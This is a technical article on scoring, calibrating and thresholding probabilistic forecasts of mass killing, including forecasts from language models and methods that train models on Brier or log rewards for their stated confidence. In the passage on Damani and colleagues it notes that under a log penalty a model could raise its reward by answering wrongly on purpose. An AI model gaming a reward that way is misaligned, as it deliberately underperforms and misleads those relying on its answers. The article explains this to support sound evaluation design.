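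Lerch and colleagues also simulated the effect. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the good forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two studies of AI weather models that still evaluated forecasts only for extreme events that occurred, so false alarms did not count against the models.

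Including both groups isn't enough if the evaluator gives them different weights. Lerch and colleagues show that a proper score becomes improper when its weight depends on the outcome. If each escalating case has weight w₁ and each control has weight w₀, the report with the best expected Brier score is:

p = w₁q / [w₁q + w₀(1 − q)]

Suppose 20 of 1,000 countries have a mass killing, and an evaluator averages the Brier scores separately for countries with and without a killing, then takes the mean of the two averages. Each country with a killing counts 49 times as much as each country without one, so the best report for a country with a 2% risk is 50%. Bayes' rule makes the same conversion from a population with a 2% base rate to one where half the countries have a killing. A model that answered the question as written, with 2%, would score badly. The simple average over all 1,000 countries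 doesn't have this problem.

Hit rates and false-alarm rates also separate cases by outcome, but they are safe as long as the evaluator reads them together.

### How the two rules treat rare events

The Brier and log scores both favour the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. If the true risk of mass killing is 3%, these are the expected penalties beyond those for a forecast of 3%:

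| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0009 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.0049 | 0.037 |

When the true probability is 3%, the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 3%, although one is three times the other. It penalizes 1% and 5% equally, since both are two points off, while the log score's penalty for the error is more than twice as large at 1% as at 5%. A forecast of 0% also gets a better expected Brier score than 10%. Serafini and colleagues show that, for any true probability below 50%, a forecast of 0% beats every forecast more than twice as high as the truth.

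Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to abandon the Brier score. In his example, an event happens 10% of the time. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%, and the first gets the better Brier score. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that regularly happens. He recommends a logarithmic score instead. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on how people will use the forecasts. They suggest the log score may be right for an alarm system, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. That argument applies to early warning of mass killing, where telling a government that a 3% risk is zero could do far more harm than telling it the risk is 10%.

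Both rules still need many cases. If the true risk is 3% in every case, the expected difference in Brier score between forecasts of 1% and 3% reaches twice its standard error after about 1,200 cases, or about 840 with the log score. Serafini and colleagues found the same difficulty when they compared earthquake forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% for each of 10,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude. Both scores clearly favoured the higher forecast only if there were more than 12 earthquakes, but only about ten would be expected even if that forecast were correct.

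Averaging scores over rare and common events can hide most of a forecaster's skill on the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions at a base rate of 50% and 50 at a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.1. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. An evaluator could also report the rare questions separately, which is safe because the grouping doesn't depend on the outcomes.

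### Clipping forecasts of 0% and 100%

With the log score, a single forecast of 0% before a mass killing makes a model's average score infinite, however good its other forecasts are. Language models do write extreme probabilities, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Dai and Wang's study. A forecast of 0% for a country may also be just a small risk rounded to zero.

Evaluators can avoid the infinite penalty by clipping, which means replacing 0% with a small number such as 1% and 100% with 99%. But the choice of number can determine which model scores better. Suppose that 2 of 100 countries have a mass killing. One model answers 2% for every country. The other answers 50% for one of the two and 0% for the remaining 99, including the second country with a mass killing.

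| Replacement for 0% | Log score, always 2% | Log score, 50% once and 0% otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| 0.1% | 0.098 | 0.077 |
| 0.01% | 0.098 | 0.099 |

The second model scores better with the first two replacements and slightly worse with the third. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of human forecasters who often entered 0% or 100%, used the Brier score because choosing one adjustment over another is hard to justify.

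The evaluator can at least fix the limit before seeing any forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, used a log score with a built-in limit. Each forecast consisted of 1,000 possible death counts, divided among 11 ranges from zero to more than 1,000. The formula, given in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), adds one to the number of forecast values in each range. The lowest possible probability for a range is therefore 1 in 1,011, or about 0.1%, and the highest is about 99%. In a test of language models, the prompt could state such limits and allow decimals, so that a model can express a risk of 0.3%.

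### Comparison with a base-rate forecast

If mass killing occurs in 2% of cases, a model that answers 0% every time gets a Brier score of 0.02. Lower scores are better, but this one doesn't show that the model forecasts better than a model that scored 0.102 on a set where mass killing is more common. Hoessly cautions against comparing Brier scores between sets in which the event is not equally common.

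A skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (model's score / reference score)

The usual reference forecaster gives every case the base rate b, so its expected Brier score is b(1 − b). A skill of 1 means perfect scores, 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and a negative value means the model did worse. In the eight-scenario example, the reference score is 0.25, which gives the probabilities a skill of 0.59 and the yes or no answers, read as 100% and 0%, a skill of 0. The same formula works with the log score. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a version of it and argues that the log score suits rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

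A model that uses the base rate of the wrong population can have a negative skill even if it ranks the accounts perfectly. If the invented model had used the worldwide base rate of 2%, it would have given the escalating scenarios probabilities between 3% and 15.5%. Its Brier score on the eight accounts would be 0.43, for a skill of −0.71. An evaluator needs to measure discrimination separately, or split the Brier score into its parts, to tell this model from one that can't rank the accounts at all.

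Good forecasts can have low skill scores. Suppose half the countries have a 1% risk and the other half 3%. A forecaster who knew every country's exact risk would have a Brier skill of only 0.5% and a log skill of 2.7%. Hoessly explains that perfect predictions score close to the base-rate forecast whenever the true risks are all close to the average.

The choice of reference also matters. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their written confidence in their answers. The reference was a random guess among four options with a stated confidence of 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, a human volunteer scored 0.105, and five models did worse than the reference.

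That reference is easy to beat for a model that gets most answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.173 by giving 100% confidence for every answer and 0.143 by always giving 82.7%. Against this stricter reference of 0.143, its skill is about 0.28, so its confidence contained some information about which answers were wrong.

### Training a model with a Brier-type penalty

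Because a proper score is best at the true probability, developers can also use it to train models. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the idea to written confidence. A model answers a question and then writes a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence. Before it writes the number, the researchers read off the probability wᵢ that it assigns to each possible number i. The training penalty is the average Brier penalty over all 101 numbers:

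penalty = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the answer was wrong and the model gave a probability of 0.7 to writing 90 and 0.3 to writing 50. The penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642, and training shifts probability towards lower numbers. Over many questions, the expected penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct. Li and colleagues prove this, and it follows from the same algebra that shows the ordinary Brier score is proper. The method needs only a record of which answers were right and wrong, not a target confidence for each answer.

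Li and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions, then tested them on new questions of that kind and on four other question sets. Llama 3.1 8B's average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.67. The higher AUROC shows that the training did more than lower all the model's probabilities. Qwen2.5 7B improved much less, and its average calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.29. The proof describes the point where the penalty is smallest, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it depends on the data, the model and the training process.

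In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to improve its answers and its confidence together. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If it reports its true chance p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the log penalty, the model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Compared with training for correctness alone, the Brier reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions like those in training and from 0.46 to 0.21 on six other sets of questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar reward.

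All three methods train the model to predict whether its own answer is correct. If the question were whether an account describes the prelude to genocide, the model would learn to state how likely its yes or no is to match the label. Training it to forecast would require y to record whether mass killing followed. Even 2,000 training cases would be hard to find, because new mass killings are so rare. The model would also learn the base rate of its training set, so if half of those cases led to mass killing, its probabilities would be far too high for most real countries.

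## Calibration curves on a small set of scenarios

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, compares a model's stated probabilities with how often mass killing followed. An evaluator can use it to check whether the probabilities are too high, too low or too extreme.

### Drawing the curve

In an invented test, a model forecasts 100 accounts of persecution, half of which escalate. It gives 20% to fifty accounts, of which 10 escalate, and 80% to the other fifty, of which 40 escalate. The evaluator draws the curve in three steps:

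1. Group accounts with similar forecasts. Here there are two groups of fifty.
2. Calculate each group's mean forecast and the share of its accounts that escalated. Here the two figures are 20% and 20% in one group, and 80% and 80% in the other.
3. Plot a point for each group, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the share that escalated on the vertical axis.

Both points lie on the diagonal, where the two figures are equal, so the model is well calibrated on these accounts. A point below the diagonal means the forecasts overstated the risk, and a point above it means they understated it. If the model had been overconfident and given the same two groups 5% and 95%, the first point would be 15 percentage points above the diagonal and the second 15 points below it. A model that assumes too high a base rate tends to have all its points below the diagonal.

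When a model writes only a few different numbers, the evaluator can make a group for each one. Token probabilities are nearly all different, so the evaluator has to divide the scale into ranges, or bins, and a small change in the bins can alter the curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* shows that 9, 10 and 11 equal bins produce drastically different curves for the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger.

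The paper recommends isotonic regression, which finds the bins automatically. It assumes that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The method sorts the cases by forecast and, wherever one group has a lower frequency than the group before it, merges the two. But it can't make up for a lack of cases. In the eight-scenario example from the first section, no account with a forecast of 55% or less escalated and every account with 60% or more did. Isotonic regression would put the true risk at 0% for a forecast of 55% and at 100% for one of 60%.

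### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the curve in one number. It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |fₖ − oₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k, n is the total, fₖ is the group's mean forecast and oₖ is the share of its cases that escalated. The ECE is 0 for the forecasts of 20% and 80%, and 0.15 for the forecasts of 5% and 95%.

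A model can have an ECE of 0 without being able to rank the accounts. If it answered 50% for all 100, its AUROC would be only 0.5, but its ECE would be 0 because a constant forecast at the base rate is calibrated by definition, as Cruz and colleagues point out.

Such a forecast can beat leading models. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were true. The last row of the table shows Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, after the researchers trained it with a Brier reward. They measured calibration error with a smoothed curve instead of bins.

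| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.193 |

The two leading models ranked the hypotheses much better than chance, but their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues also tried telling models to start from a prior of 50%, the true base rate. This improved calibration modestly but made the rankings worse. Stating the base rate in a question about persecution may also make rankings worse.

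### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into three parts, which show how much of it comes from poor calibration:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The base rate b is the share of all cases that escalated. Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every model tested on the same cases.

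In the invented test, the two groups escalate 20% and 80% of the time. Both frequencies are 30 percentage points from the base rate of 50%, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| 50% for every account | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

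Overconfidence adds 0.0225, the square of the 15-point error, to the second version's Brier score. Both versions have the same resolution because they put the same accounts in the same groups. Both also have an AUROC of 0.80.

The split is exact only if all forecasts in a group are equal, but it is close enough to show what went wrong in the biology test. Claude Opus 5 had a reliability of 0.079 and a resolution of 0.050. With perfect calibration, it would have scored about 0.20, below the constant forecast's 0.25.

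If the evaluator counts every probability above 50% as an alarm, the first two versions in the table raise the same alarms. Each flags 40 of the 50 escalating scenarios and 10 of the 50 controls, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Overconfidence changes the alarms only if it moves a forecast across the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the calibrated version would flag all 100 scenarios, while the overconfident version would still flag 50.

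Even a perfectly calibrated model produces false alarms. Of the accounts it rates at 80%, one in five will be a control. To reduce false alarms without missing more genocides, the evaluator needs a model that better distinguishes genocides from controls.

### What five accounts can show

A real test may have only a handful of accounts at each probability. If the true risk is p, the share of n accounts that escalate has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For five accounts at 30%, this is √(0.21/5), or about 20 percentage points. Even if 30% is right, there is about a one in six chance that none of the five will escalate, and about the same chance that at least three will. The evaluator would need 21 accounts at 30% to reduce the standard error to 10 points, and 84 to reduce it to 5.

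These chance deviations also inflate the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model forecasts 50 accounts, five each at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If the accounts are grouped by forecast, the model's expected ECE is about 0.145, almost as large as the 0.15 of the overconfident model in the invented test. With ten times as many accounts, it would still be about 0.045.

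Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. In samples of 200 cases with 15 bins, the ECE was systematically large. The bias can also lead to bad decisions. When they used the ECE to choose among three ways of correcting the probabilities of ten image classifiers, they chose the best one for only three classifiers. With a less biased measure, they chose the best one for seven.

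Wider bins reduce the bias. If the evaluator puts the 50 accounts into two bins of 25, the expected ECE of the perfectly calibrated model falls from about 0.145 to 0.065. But wide bins can hide real errors. With a single bin for all 100 accounts in the earlier test, the overconfident model would have an ECE of 0, because its forecasts of 5% and 95% average 50%, which equals the observed frequency. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases are less biased than bins of equal width.

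It also helps to show how much the curve could vary by chance, using what *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* calls a consistency band. To draw the band, the evaluator assumes that every forecast probability is correct, simulates the outcomes many times and marks the range in which most of the simulated curves fall. If the real curve stays inside the band, the test has not shown that the model is miscalibrated, but on a small set the model could still be poorly calibrated.

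### Estimating a slope and an intercept

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a paper on medical predictions, cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. At one or two new mass killings a year, it would take at least a century to collect 200. For small sets, they consider it defensible to estimate only a calibration slope and intercept, which describe the whole curve with two numbers:

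log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast

In this formula, b is the slope and a is the intercept. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. To check whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, evaluators usually fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. A negative intercept then means the forecasts are too high.

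For the overconfident model in the invented test, a forecast of 5% has log odds of −2.94, and the observed frequency of 20% has log odds of −1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39/2.94 = 0.47. The errors at 95% mirror those at 5%, so the intercept is 0.

The slope needs fewer cases because it uses all the groups together. Suppose the test had only 20 accounts, ten with a forecast of 5% and ten with a forecast of 95%, and that two of the first ten and eight of the second escalated. Neither group alone would be convincing, because correct forecasts would produce a result at least this far off 9% of the time in each. But the slope would be 0.47, with a standard error of about 0.19 and a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.84, which excludes 1.

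Van Calster and colleagues warn that a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 don't guarantee a curve close to the diagonal. In the eight-scenario example, the slope can't be calculated because the model separated the two outcome groups perfectly, so a steeper slope always fits better. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* shows that the number of events needed to estimate the slope precisely depends on how common the event is and how well the model discriminates, so no single minimum suits every test.

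### Resampling scenarios instead of calls

A bootstrap gives confidence intervals for the ECE, the slope or the points on the curve. The evaluator draws scenarios at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some scenarios may appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates the result on the new set, repeats the procedure perhaps 2,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

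Each resampling draw should take a scenario together with all the model's answers to it. If an evaluator asks about five accounts 20 times each and always gets 30%, there are 100 forecasts but only five outcomes. Treating the forecasts as separate cases would give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 20. Repeated calls reduce the chance variation in the model's answers but add no evidence about how often persecution escalates. Igoe and colleagues had the same problem, with up to 17 successive forecasts for one hypothesis, so they resampled whole hypotheses with all their forecasts. Accounts of the same country in different years may also need to stay together.

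The bootstrap can't account for outcomes that are missing from the test set. If none of the five accounts given a 30% probability escalated, every resample will also show 0%, and the interval will have no width. But for any true risk up to 45%, there is at least a 5% chance that none of the five would escalate.

Bootstrap intervals for calibration error can also be too high when the true error is close to zero, because resampling adds chance deviations that mostly make the error look larger. In the biology test, the constant forecast of 50% had a calibration error of exactly 0, but its bootstrap interval ran from 0.003 to 0.019.

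### Recalibrating on held-out cases

Once an evaluator has estimated a slope and an intercept, the same formula can correct new forecasts, a method called Platt scaling. With a slope of 0.47 and an intercept of 0, it changes 5% to 20% and 95% to 80%. A positive slope keeps the accounts in the same order, so the correction can't improve the AUROC. In the biology test, Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of the specially trained models but left discrimination unchanged.

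The evaluator has to test the correction on accounts not used to fit it. Otherwise, the correction will partly fit the chance outcomes of those accounts and seem better than it is. With few accounts, the evaluator can leave out one at a time, fit the correction to the others and apply it to the one left out. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) left out one forecast at a time, but the data used for fitting could still include forecasts about the same question made on different dates or for different deadlines. The paper says its results may therefore be too optimistic. The evaluator should leave out all forecasts about the same persecution together.

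One way to avoid this work is to borrow a correction from another forecasting task. Some language models give probabilities too close to 50% on questions about future events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 put the chance that a swimming record would stand for another month at 97%, although its reasoning implied only about a 0.13% chance per week of the record being broken. A slope above 1 corrects this by moving probabilities away from 50%.

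But the same correction can worsen the forecasts of a model that doesn't need it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed slope of √3, taken from earlier work, to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. This made the Brier score 1.68% worse on 1,587 questions. In the invented test, the same slope would change the calibrated forecasts of 20% and 80% to about 8% and 92%, and raise the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174.

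The right correction for a model can also depend on the type of question. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. A correction fitted to either source could therefore make forecasts of mass killing worse.

An evaluator with few persecution cases could combine a correction fitted to them with one fitted to a larger set of forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this for forecasts from outside sources. It gives the slope and intercept fitted to a group with n known outcomes a weight of n/(n + 50), and gives the general correction the rest. With 20 persecution cases, the correction fitted to them would get a weight of 29%. This makes the result less sensitive to chance, but it helps only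 if the forecasts in the larger set have similar errors.

### Training on supply-chain disruptions

Training can improve both calibration and discrimination if there are enough outcomes to learn from. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to use recent news to estimate the probability that an index of supply problems for a country or product would rise unusually sharply in the following month. They rewarded the model with the log score on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, then tested it on 452 questions from the next four months.

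| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Share of top 10% of forecasts followed by a disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.174 | 0.143 | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.053 | 0.079 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 9% |
| Always the training base rate | about 0.045 | 0.095 | not applicable |

The paper doesn't report the ECE in the last row, but it follows from the paper's figures. Disruptions occurred in 14.9% of the training questions and 10.4% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 14.9% has an ECE of 0.045. That is lower than the trained model's 0.053, so the model's improvement from 0.174 doesn't show that it learned anything beyond the base rate. The Brier score is better evidence, because the trained model beat the constant forecast by 17%. Its highest forecasts also picked out more disruptions, 16 in 46 compared with 6 before training, according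 to the published figures.

The test contained only about 47 disruptions. Its 452 questions covered the same 113 countries and products in each of four months, and a single shock can affect many of them at once, so the results are less certain than they would be with 452 independent questions. Turtel and colleagues also caution that all their data come from the period since 2022, when disruption stayed above its pre-pandemic level.

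The trained model might be more careful with probabilities on other subjects. An automated check found that it referred to a base rate in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. That habit would help it forecast mass killing, provided it didn't use the 15% base rate for supply disruptions. But we have little reason to expect it to be better at telling which persecutions will escalate.

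Igoe and colleagues' results support this distinction. They trained one model on two fields of biology and another on all three, then tested both on the third field. The model trained on two fields achieved 58% to 86% of the other model's improvement in reliability, depending on the field tested, but essentially none of its improvement in resolution. It had learned a suitable range of probabilities but not how to rank hypotheses in the new field. Even the better calibration may not transfer to mass killing, because all three fields had a base rate of 50%, which Igoe and colleagues say may explain the result.

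### When the base rate changes

A calibration curve from a test in which half the accounts escalate doesn't apply to a population in which mass killing is rare. If the base rate were 2% and the model from the invented test kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, its forecasts of 80% and 20% would correspond to risks of 7.5% and 0.5%, as in the conversion table in the second section.

Both points would move from the diagonal to far below it, and the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.31, even though the model would still separate escalating cases from controls equally well. Recalibrating on the original test set would not prevent this, because the forecasts were already calibrated there. If the escalating cases and controls otherwise resemble those in the test, the slope stays the same and the new intercept can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

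Medical researchers face the same problem when they move a model between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer, and that adjusting the intercept is often the first step in updating the model.

It may not be possible to tell from the base rates alone whether a model's estimates will be too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model's estimates there were too high overall, with an intercept of −1.04, although the higher rate of disease would suggest they were too low. They were also too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration. That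 was possible because about 2,000 of them had the disease, far more cases than anyone will have for mass killing.

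## Turning probabilities into alarms and comparing false-alarm rates

A yes or no answer already includes a decision about whether to raise an alarm, but a probability has to be compared with a threshold that the evaluator chooses. If a model gives a control a 30% chance of mass killing, that counts as a false alarm at a threshold of 20% but not at 50%. The choice of threshold can determine which question seems to produce fewer false alarms.

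### How the threshold changes the false-alarm rate

In the eight-scenario example from the first section, the model gave the escalating scenarios 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and the controls 55%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The table shows what happens when an evaluator counts every probability at or above a threshold as an alarm.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 50% |
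| 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.58 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 0% |
| Yes or no answers | 100% | 50% |

With a threshold of 0.35, the probabilities produce the same alarms as the yes or no answers. A threshold of 0.5 halves the false-alarm rate and 0.58 reduces it to zero, and neither threshold misses an escalating scenario. An evaluator could therefore use the same eight probabilities to report that asking for a probability makes no difference, halves the false alarms or eliminates them. The last claim is especially weak, because zero alarms in four controls is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 49%.

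The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results for every threshold, so there is no need to choose one. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. A threshold above all the forecasts raises no alarms, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up each time an escalating scenario triggers an alarm and to the right each time a control does. In the example, it goes straight up to a hit rate of 100% and then straight across. Random guessing would follow the diagonal.

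AUROC is the area under this curve, which is 1.0 here. The yes or no answers give only one point, with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. The area under the straight lines joining that point to the bottom left and top right corners is 0.75, the same score we got for the yes or no answers by counting pairs in the first section.

Halving all the probabilities would leave the curve unchanged, but a threshold of 50% would then catch none of the escalating scenarios. An evaluator who treats 50% as the cutoff for a yes may therefore mistake a model that gives low probabilities for one that can't recognize danger.

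### Deriving the threshold from costs

A threshold can also follow from how bad the two kinds of error are. If an official raises an alarm when the probability of mass killing is p, it will be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Without an alarm, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

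If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad, and few people would say that a needless inquiry is as bad as an unforeseen genocide.

A miss should count for less than the whole harm of a mass killing, because an alarm might not have prevented it. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, points out that early warning is less useful if preventive action doesn't work, or if it costs about as much as responding to the crisis later. Suppose that sending a team of mediators costs 1 unit, a mass killing does 250 units of harm, and mediators prevent one in ten. If a mass killing would otherwise happen, sending them saves 25 units on average, or 24 after subtracting their cost, so the alarm threshold is 4%. If they prevented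 only one in fifty, the net saving would be 4 units and the threshold would rise to 20%.

Nobody can precisely measure the harm of a miss or a false alarm, but we can also use the rule to work out how an official weighs the two from the risks they would act on. An official who would act on a risk of 10% but not on one of 5% is treating a miss as between 9 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule requires probabilities calibrated for the population in which the official has to act. All eight forecasts in the example are above 4%, so applying that threshold to them directly would give a false-alarm rate of 100%. After the second section's conversion to a 2% base rate, the same threshold would give three hits and no false alarms. This 4% threshold corresponds to about 67% in the original test set.

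### What early-warning systems achieve

The Early Warning Project's 4% threshold caught 71% of new mass killings, with about twenty false alarms for each. A 4% threshold is appropriate if a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, but the project chose it because it flags roughly the same countries as its list of the 30 highest-ranked, not by weighing misses against false alarms.

No threshold would make most of the alarms from the project's statistical model correct. If the project set the threshold low enough to catch at least 80% of new mass killings, more than 95% of its alarms would be false. Ulfelder uses an invented example to show why the rarity of such events makes this almost unavoidable. Civil wars begin in five of 150 countries each year, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those five and 80% of the rest. It flags 33 countries, but civil wars begin in only four of them. Even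 if the model classified 95% correctly, which Ulfelder did not expect to see in his lifetime, it would still flag 12 countries to catch five wars.

The twenty false alarms make the Early Warning Project's model look somewhat worse than it is. The project scores each year separately, so a country that stays above 4% for a decade without a new mass killing adds ten false alarms, as Sierra Leone did from 1994 to 2003. A warning that comes too early also counts as false, even if a mass killing begins soon after the two-year period ends. But 55% of the new mass killings began while another was already under way in the same country, so the 71% doesn't measure how well the model detects danger in countries that are still at peace.

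The model's probabilities were also too high in this historical test. The average forecast was about 3%, but at most 1.6% of the forecasts could have come true, because there were 33 new mass killings in 4,169 country-years and each could fall within the two-year period of two forecasts. If the actual risk was about 2% when the forecast was 4%, flagging a country at 4% would make sense only if missing a mass killing were about 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

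All these accuracy figures come from the Early Warning Project's 2020 analysis. The project's *Methodology* still relies on that analysis and describes updated results as forthcoming. In its 2025–26 edition, the project counts the top 30 countries as high risk. This rule suits an organization that can study only a limited number of countries, but it raises 30 alarms even in a calm year. It also doesn't work for an analyst who has only one account of persecution.

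In the historical test, the top 30 included 21 of the 33 new mass killings, or 64%. For three of the twelve misses, Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, the model had too little data to produce a forecast. Excluding those three would raise the hit rate to 70%. When a language model refuses to answer, an evaluator must likewise choose whether to count the case as a miss or exclude it.

The Atrocity Forecasting Project, which academic researchers run, draws a stricter line. It published a list of the 15 countries most at risk of genocide or politicide, the destruction of a political group, between 2011 and 2015. Goldsmith and Butcher, in *Genocide Forecasting*, compared the list with three records of what happened. For the 142 countries that the project had ranked, their counts were:

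| What counted as the event | Hits | Hit rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A United Nations warning about the country | 4 of 12 | 33% | 11 of 130 | 8% |
| "Extermination" stage, according to the group Genocide Watch | 4 of 9 | 44% | 11 of 133 | 8% |
| Genocide or politicide in the Political Instability Task Force's data | 1 of 2 | 50% | 14 of 140 | 10% |

The project's true-negative rates, the shares of quiet countries it correctly left off the list, were 92%, 92% and 90%. The project caught a smaller share of events than the Early Warning Project, but it also flagged a smaller share of countries, so the hit rates alone don't show which model is better.

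The 50% in the last row is one hit in two events, so it is almost useless for predicting future accuracy. The percentage in the first row is a little too low because it leaves out Burundi, which was on the list and received a UN warning in 2015. Including Burundi gives five hits in 13, or 38%. A UN warning is also a forecast and doesn't prove that genocide occurred. All four hits in the second row date from 2011, before the project published its list in August 2012, although its model used data only up to 2010.

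### Who should set the threshold

An official may object that a probability still leaves them with the hardest part, deciding whether to act. The Wire reported a probability of 7.5% for India, but a foreign ministry can't tell from that figure whether to send anyone, whereas it could take a yes as advice. Ulfelder describes the frustration of a decision-maker who receives a list of 33 high-risk countries but can take serious preventive action in only a handful of them.

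But a yes depends on a threshold that the official did not choose and can't see. A language model has no information about the expense of an inquiry to the ministry or the other work its staff would have to neglect. The right threshold also depends on the action. An analyst might read more reports at 2%, while a government might wait for 30% before evacuating its citizens. Given a probability, each can apply their own threshold, but a yes at an unknown threshold may be wrong for either decision.

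The Early Warning Project in effect recommends two thresholds in its 2024–25 edition. It asks policy makers to consider whether they are paying enough attention to each of the top 30 countries. In-depth assessments take far more resources, so it advises reserving them for countries with a relatively high risk and opportunities for prevention.

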